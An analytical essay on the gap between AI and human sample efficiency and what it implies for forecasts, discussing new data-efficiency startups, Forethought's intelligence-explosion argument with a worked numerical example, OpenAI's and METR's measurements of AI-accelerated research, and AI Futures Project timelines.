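If Knoche is right, larger models and better engineering should produce steady gains in learning on the job, whereas Byrnes's view implies that those gains should level off well below the level of a competent new hire until someone has a different idea. The evidence so far tends to support Knoche on narrow tasks, where better training has repeatedly improved ordinary transformers. It doesn't yet favor either view on learning that has to last for months.

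### Two companies betting on something new

Investors have funded the search for that different idea. Flapping Airplanes, which Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in late 2025, raised $180 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. This overlaps with the corrected range for language, 36,000 to 360,000, and both ranges describe learning from scratch. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* argues that data rather than computing power now limits AI, but Sequoia has invested in the company.

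In October, Flapping Airplanes raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. It had no product, but it had begun writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector said getting 10% more from each chip would be enormously valuable. That may be a sensible business, but it saves computation without reducing the amount of data a model needs.

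Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 because he thought such basic research was not a priority there, and founded Core Automation. He aims to build a model that needs 100 times less data and learns continuously from experience. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says the company is developing learning algorithms beyond pretraining and RL, and architectures that scale better than transformers. The company plans to automate its own research first. Sacra's *Core Automation*, a profile for investors, reports that the company had raised $100 million and was in talks in May at a valuation of about $4 billion.

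Neither company appears to have published a result on data efficiency, so these figures are goals. The valuations show that well-informed people think the companies are worth investing in, but an investor can reasonably back an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success.

A hundredfold reduction in training data would still leave models using about 360 to 3,600 times as much language as a person. That reduction might not require a new architecture. Tests of known methods for pretraining on scarce text suggest that they can reduce the data needed by a factor of about 21, and perhaps more, although researchers have tested them only on small amounts of text.

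The choice of comparison will therefore matter a great deal if either company announces a breakthrough. Diffusion models, pre-pretraining on artificial patterns and HRM all looked much more data-efficient than ordinary transformers until somebody trained an ordinary transformer with the same care. A new design should have to beat a strongly regularized ensemble trained for many passes over the same text, with the computing power of both reported, because beating the standard recipe, which uses each page only once, would prove very little.

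## What the gap implies for forecasts

People who agree that AI learns from thousands of times as much data as humans do can still make very different forecasts for the next five years. Some expect a long wait before someone finds a way to close this gap, and some expect a sudden jump once someone does. Others think employers will automate one kind of work after another, and that this won't require closing the gap.

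### Why the forecasts differ

If most jobs require human-like learning and no known method leads to it, the wait for AI that can do those jobs will be long. Extrapolating a trend can't predict when someone will have a new idea, so Bouchard's list of unsolved problems in basic research doesn't imply a particular date.

The forecast of a sudden jump also assumes that the missing algorithm needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough. If he is right, a company that found the algorithm could train 100,000 separate learners on 100,000 such cards, and the more wasteful present methods are, the bigger the jump would be. Someone who shares Byrnes's view can therefore expect little progress on this problem for years and then a great deal at once.

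Automation can proceed steadily without new ideas, because developers can spread the cost of inefficient training over many users, and a few people can provide any local knowledge that AI can't get from notes and long contexts. On this view, sample efficiency affects how much it costs to train each new skill more than which jobs AI can eventually do.

The labs hope to solve sample efficiency sooner by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers work on the problem, according to Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Patel asks whether AIs that learn so inefficiently can solve the remaining research problems, and promises to answer in a later essay. He thinks most people reason badly about this, either assuming that "God pops out the other end" or dismissing the possibility that AI will speed up AI research.

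### How inefficient AI could find a better way to learn

AI research is a single occupation, so developers can afford to train models for it inefficiently. The fullest account of what might happen next is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It describes this route:

1. Developers use present methods, and a lot of data, to make AI as good as people at AI research.
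2. Many copies of that AI improve AI software inside a data center, and each improvement makes them better researchers. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.
3. The copies eventually produce a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does, or less.
4. AI companies use the new algorithm to learn thousands of other jobs.

If a learning algorithm developed on simulated tasks also works in a real office, nobody has to collect millions of examples of every job. Forethought argues that it could, because the algorithm is separate from the network it trains. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network to master either game. The transformer was designed for text and is now also used for images and robots. Developers could also test for transfer directly, for example by developing a method on mathematics and programming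 and then trying it on specialist accounting software or complicated government computer systems.

This reply is persuasive about algorithms in general, but some improvements don't transfer. The change that raised the Tiny Recursive Model's Sudoku score reduced its maze score to zero, and the optimizer Muon lost most of its advantage as models grew. A laboratory would have to test each promising method on large models and many kinds of tasks, which takes time and computing power.

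Forethought names several ways to reach human sample efficiency, including better training from scratch, better learning in context, synthetic data and a new approach. It is unsure about training from scratch because nobody knows how much language models' sample efficiency has improved. It expects learning in context to need a memory made of internal "thoughts" instead of words. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games makes learning in context look like the most promising of the four, though only for short sessions so far.

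### Three kinds of shortage

Data could run short in quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought worries least about quantity, because better software means getting the same abilities from less data and computing power, and because researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment.

However, some improvements only help in larger training runs. If algorithms would improve half as fast without growth in computing power, Forethought thinks the slowdown could prevent the explosion altogether. It classes this dependence as a shortage of computing power and leaves it out of its conclusion about data. That is reasonable, but a forecast of whether the explosion will happen has to include it.

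Good training examples become harder to get once AI is better than the people it learns from. Until then, developers can buy demonstrations from experts, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Beyond the level of the best experts, AI has nobody left to copy, so it would have to produce better examples by thinking for longer, or invent practice tasks harder than any that exist. This is possible because setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it, but it is more work than copying. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when AI passes the best people. It adds that developers are already close to that point in many fields, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

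### The paradigm tax

The shortage most closely related to sample efficiency is a shortage of writing about a particular topic. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers even while it learns less efficiently, because its speed, knowledge and number of copies will make up the difference. Much of that knowledge comes from human writing. A model learns how the transformer works from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, and would learn it much less well from the 2017 paper alone.

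If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written tutorials about it, so the next model will use it less skillfully than it uses the transformer. AI could therefore fall behind people at the techniques it invents, even if it equals them at those it inherited. Forethought calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

An AI that needs thousands of examples to learn a technique would gain little from training on a single write-up of its own discovery. It would have to generate a large and varied collection of explanations, programs and exercises, and text written by AI often teaches models less than human text does. Companies could also improve sample efficiency or rely more on learning in context, since a model that can master a technique from a few examples doesn't need such a collection.

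Forethought would be surprised if all these shortages together more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is less confident about the stage before. It says a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research if RL keeps generalizing poorly to new tasks. The optimistic conclusion in the paper's title therefore applies only after AI has caught up with human researchers, and the largest delay may come before that.

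Learning all the other jobs would then take more data, but not much time. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. It would have to learn local knowledge by shadowing the one person who does the job. Many firms would refuse to share such recordings, since their private data often keeps competitors away. Forethought expects deals in which a firm gets exclusive use of the AI that learned from its data, and guesses that AI will automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This timetable seems tight for infrequent work, since four months of recordings would contain only four month-end procedures per client and perhaps no annual accounts.

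### A numerical example

Forethought's central claim is that even if a shortage makes every step of progress take 50% longer, each step can still take less time than the one before.

Suppose each step cuts the data a model needs by a factor of ten. Five steps make a factor of 100,000, which is within the corrected range for the gap in language. With no shortage of data, let the first step take 12 months and each later step take 80% as long as the last, because better AI is doing the research. Step n then takes

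12 × 0.8^(n−1) × h months,

where h is the handicap from a shortage of data.

| Step | No handicap | Every step 50% longer | Handicap grows 1.5 times per step | 50% longer, and never under 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 25.9 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 31.1 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 37.3 | 12 |
| Total | 40 months | 61 months | 134 months | 68 months |

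Forethought's arithmetic is right if the handicap is constant. The five steps then take 50% longer in total, but progress accelerates as before. If the handicap instead grows by 25% or more per step, it cancels the benefit of better researchers in this example, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

Forethought assumes a constant handicap because little has been written about any new technique. The handicap seems more likely to shrink, since each step makes the AI a more efficient learner. But it could also grow, because the first replacement for the transformer would still have a lot in common with what people have written about, while the fifth might have almost nothing. Nobody has measured either effect.

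The last column shows the effect of a minimum time per step. Testing whether a new algorithm can learn a job over a year, for example, might take a laboratory a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes this kind of limit and shows that progress can't accelerate towards infinity unless the time per round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. With a minimum, progress can still be fast, as the 68-month total shows, but it stops accelerating.

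### What OpenAI's agents can do

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a workshop held in July 2025, before much of this evidence existed. Some of the experts there expected AI to automate AI research fully, while others considered its use in research a mundane extension of existing software tools.

OpenAI has since measured how often its coding agents finish real research tasks without help (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the models may have improved by more or less than these figures suggest.

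The rates vary widely with the kind of work. The figures below also come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some of the figures overlap because they mix broad categories with narrower tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
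|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The 29% figure matters most for sample efficiency, because AI that could reliably build practice environments would make the current, inefficient way of adding skills much cheaper. For now, people have to do or repair most of that work.

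Inventing a better learning algorithm also takes ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed two months later, and pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas for it in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that one researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but many improvements in sample efficiency would come from pretraining.

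Judgment is a more persistent weakness. OpenAI's researchers complained that agents lack research taste, and in September the company said the agents rarely did high-level planning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same pattern in Claude, which can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

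### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Success on separate tasks doesn't show how much faster the research as a whole is going. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. In its November 5 report, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they were between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

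The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that most of the help comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees put their productivity gain at about 12 times, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

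OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. iXBT reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the same index, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison with Anthropic is rough, because METR measured Anthropic against the company's own earlier pace.

METR found no sign that a lack of data, algorithms or computing power would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident of this. That counts against the strongest forecasts of a long wait. However, METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Remote work also includes tasks that are not easy to check, such as learning a client's habits over several months.

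Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw Anthropic's historical figures on data efficiency, but outsiders can't tell whether the models improved by learning more from each example or by training on more and better examples. The first would support the hope that AI is already helping to close the gap, while the second would fit Patel's view that data drives progress.

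### Proofs as evidence of new ideas

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that an inefficient learner can produce something new. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The proof could not have been in the training data, but the method may have come from elsewhere. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

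A result in computer science is better evidence of originality. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, in less than exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with AI. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI also reports advances on open problems in geometry and cryptography.

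These results show that models can do more than recombine solutions they have seen. They are weaker evidence about how much a model learns from each attempt. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, together they did about 100 years of continuous work. That much effort is useful in mathematics because the question is fixed, failed attempts use up only computing power, and a program can check a finished proof.

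AI agents can do part of the search for a better learning algorithm. On benchmarks such as Slowrun and BabyLM, they can try thousands of variations and keep whatever scores best. Qiushi Engine's BabyLM entry is an early example. AI may therefore find ways to learn more from a fixed body of text fairly soon. It is harder to search this way for an algorithm that can learn a job over several months, because each test is slow and there is no agreed way to score the results.

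### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, brought its forecasts forward in November, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical pace. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

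All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would let it automate all white-collar work.

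| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, fitted to the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The August model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the length of the coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue to estimate when AI will automate coding. None of these inputs measures sample efficiency, so an improvement in sample efficiency would affect the forecast only by raising one of them.

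This omission is defensible in the forecast about the AI researcher, because a laboratory can supply unlimited data about its own work. It is a bigger problem in the forecast about white-collar work. To beat experts at virtually all tasks, an AI would have to learn the knowledge specific to a workplace at least as quickly as they do, so the forecast depends on AI either closing the gap by then or finding a way around it. The agreement between forecasting methods is also weaker support than it looks, because most of them extend recent trends at the same few companies.

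### What to watch for

The most useful number for forecasting would be how much expert data a laboratory needs to teach a model one new skill. A slow decline as AI took over more occupations would be evidence for a forecast of steady automation. If the amount fell tenfold a year, that would suggest that AI research was solving the sample-efficiency problem, especially if researchers also began to credit AI agents with the central ideas.

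The long wait would look more likely if models kept setting records on tests but improved no more in their third month at a job than they do now. It would also look more likely if methods that save data in small experiments kept losing their advantage in large ones, and if the acceleration at Anthropic stayed limited to work that a program can check.

Several years without major progress would be weak evidence against a sudden jump, because people who predict one expect such years first. An early sign in their favor would be a small system that learned several unrelated skills from scratch, with little data and computing power, and whose advantage grew with its size. Laboratories would then have much less reason to pay for expert data.

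The AI Futures Project's forecast will be the first that can be clearly tested. If leading laboratories still depend on people for most of their important ideas at the end of 2027, and haven't deliberately slowed down, its central prediction will have been too early.
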